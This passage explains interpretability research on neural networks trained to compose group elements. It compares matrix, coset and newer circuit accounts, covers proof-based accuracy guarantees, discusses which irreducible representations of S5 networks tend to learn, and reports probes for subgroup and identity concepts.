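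The circuit also explains why the matrix account fits so well. Suppose one wrong answer has a g that swaps the places with values 4 and 2, and another has a g that swaps those with values 4 and −4. The circuit penalizes them by 2.5 and 10, but the trace gives them the same score because each agrees with the correct answer on three objects. If a network contains many circuits whose vectors q are spread evenly over all directions, these differences average out and the total score becomes the trace, up to a constant and a scale factor. The matrices ρ(ab) can also be recovered from coset neurons. Each neuron's average activity over all pairs with the same product shows whether ab sends j to i, and the 25 averages determine ρ(ab). So neither of Chughtai and colleagues' findings shows that a network multiplies matrices.

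Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that trained networks are accurate. Their program builds an idealised network based on the account. For each pair of inputs, it computes the margin by which the idealised network scores the correct answer above the others, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right on that pair. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A similar program based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network.

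The new account also failed for most of the remaining networks. Some had different vectors q in different neurons, and others lacked neurons for some of the 25 pairs. Wu and colleagues don't treat a failed guarantee as strong evidence against an account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But they also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account can't apply to, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments.

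### What an irreducible representation leaves open

The dispute shows that weights concentrated on an irreducible representation don't establish how a network computes. All three accounts agree on the representations but differ on which functions within a representation the neurons use and how the neurons combine them. For Z_p, fixing a single frequency leaves only an amplitude and a phase open, whereas a list of weights in the standard representation of S5 has 16 free coefficients. The convergence theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* narrows the choice for squaring neurons to the form qᵀρ(x)r, but it doesn't restrict r to a finite set.

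The finite sets help explain which representations networks learn. Over 50 seeds, Chughtai and colleagues most often found the sign and standard representations and never found the six-dimensional one. The standard representation was more common than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better at a fixed weight norm. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest finite set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

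*Sequential Group Composition* derives a preference for low-dimensional representations in networks with polynomial activations and very small starting weights. With one-hot inputs and sequences of k elements, the initial advantage of a real representation of dimension d is proportional to d^(−(k−1)/2). The sign representation thus has a twofold advantage over the standard one for k = 2 and a sixteenfold advantage for k = 5. The smaller advantage at k = 2 may be why the preference was hard to see in earlier experiments with pairs. Unlike the neuron count, this formula can't distinguish the two four-dimensional representations.

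In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for other group concepts in networks trained on cyclic groups, permutations and the symmetries of polygons. Linear classifiers could detect from the hidden activations whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups. For feedforward networks, this is weak evidence of learned structure because one-hot inputs already make the distinction easy.

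They found no sign that networks treat the identity element specially. Accuracy on pairs containing the identity rose together with overall accuracy, and no network reliably predicted that composing an element with the identity leaves it unchanged if that element had been absent from training. Symmetry is a reason to expect this in networks with separate weights for the two inputs. Multiplying every a on the left by one fixed element and every b on the right by another preserves the composition table, and this can take the identity to any other element, so there is no reason for training that treats all labels alike to single out the identity.
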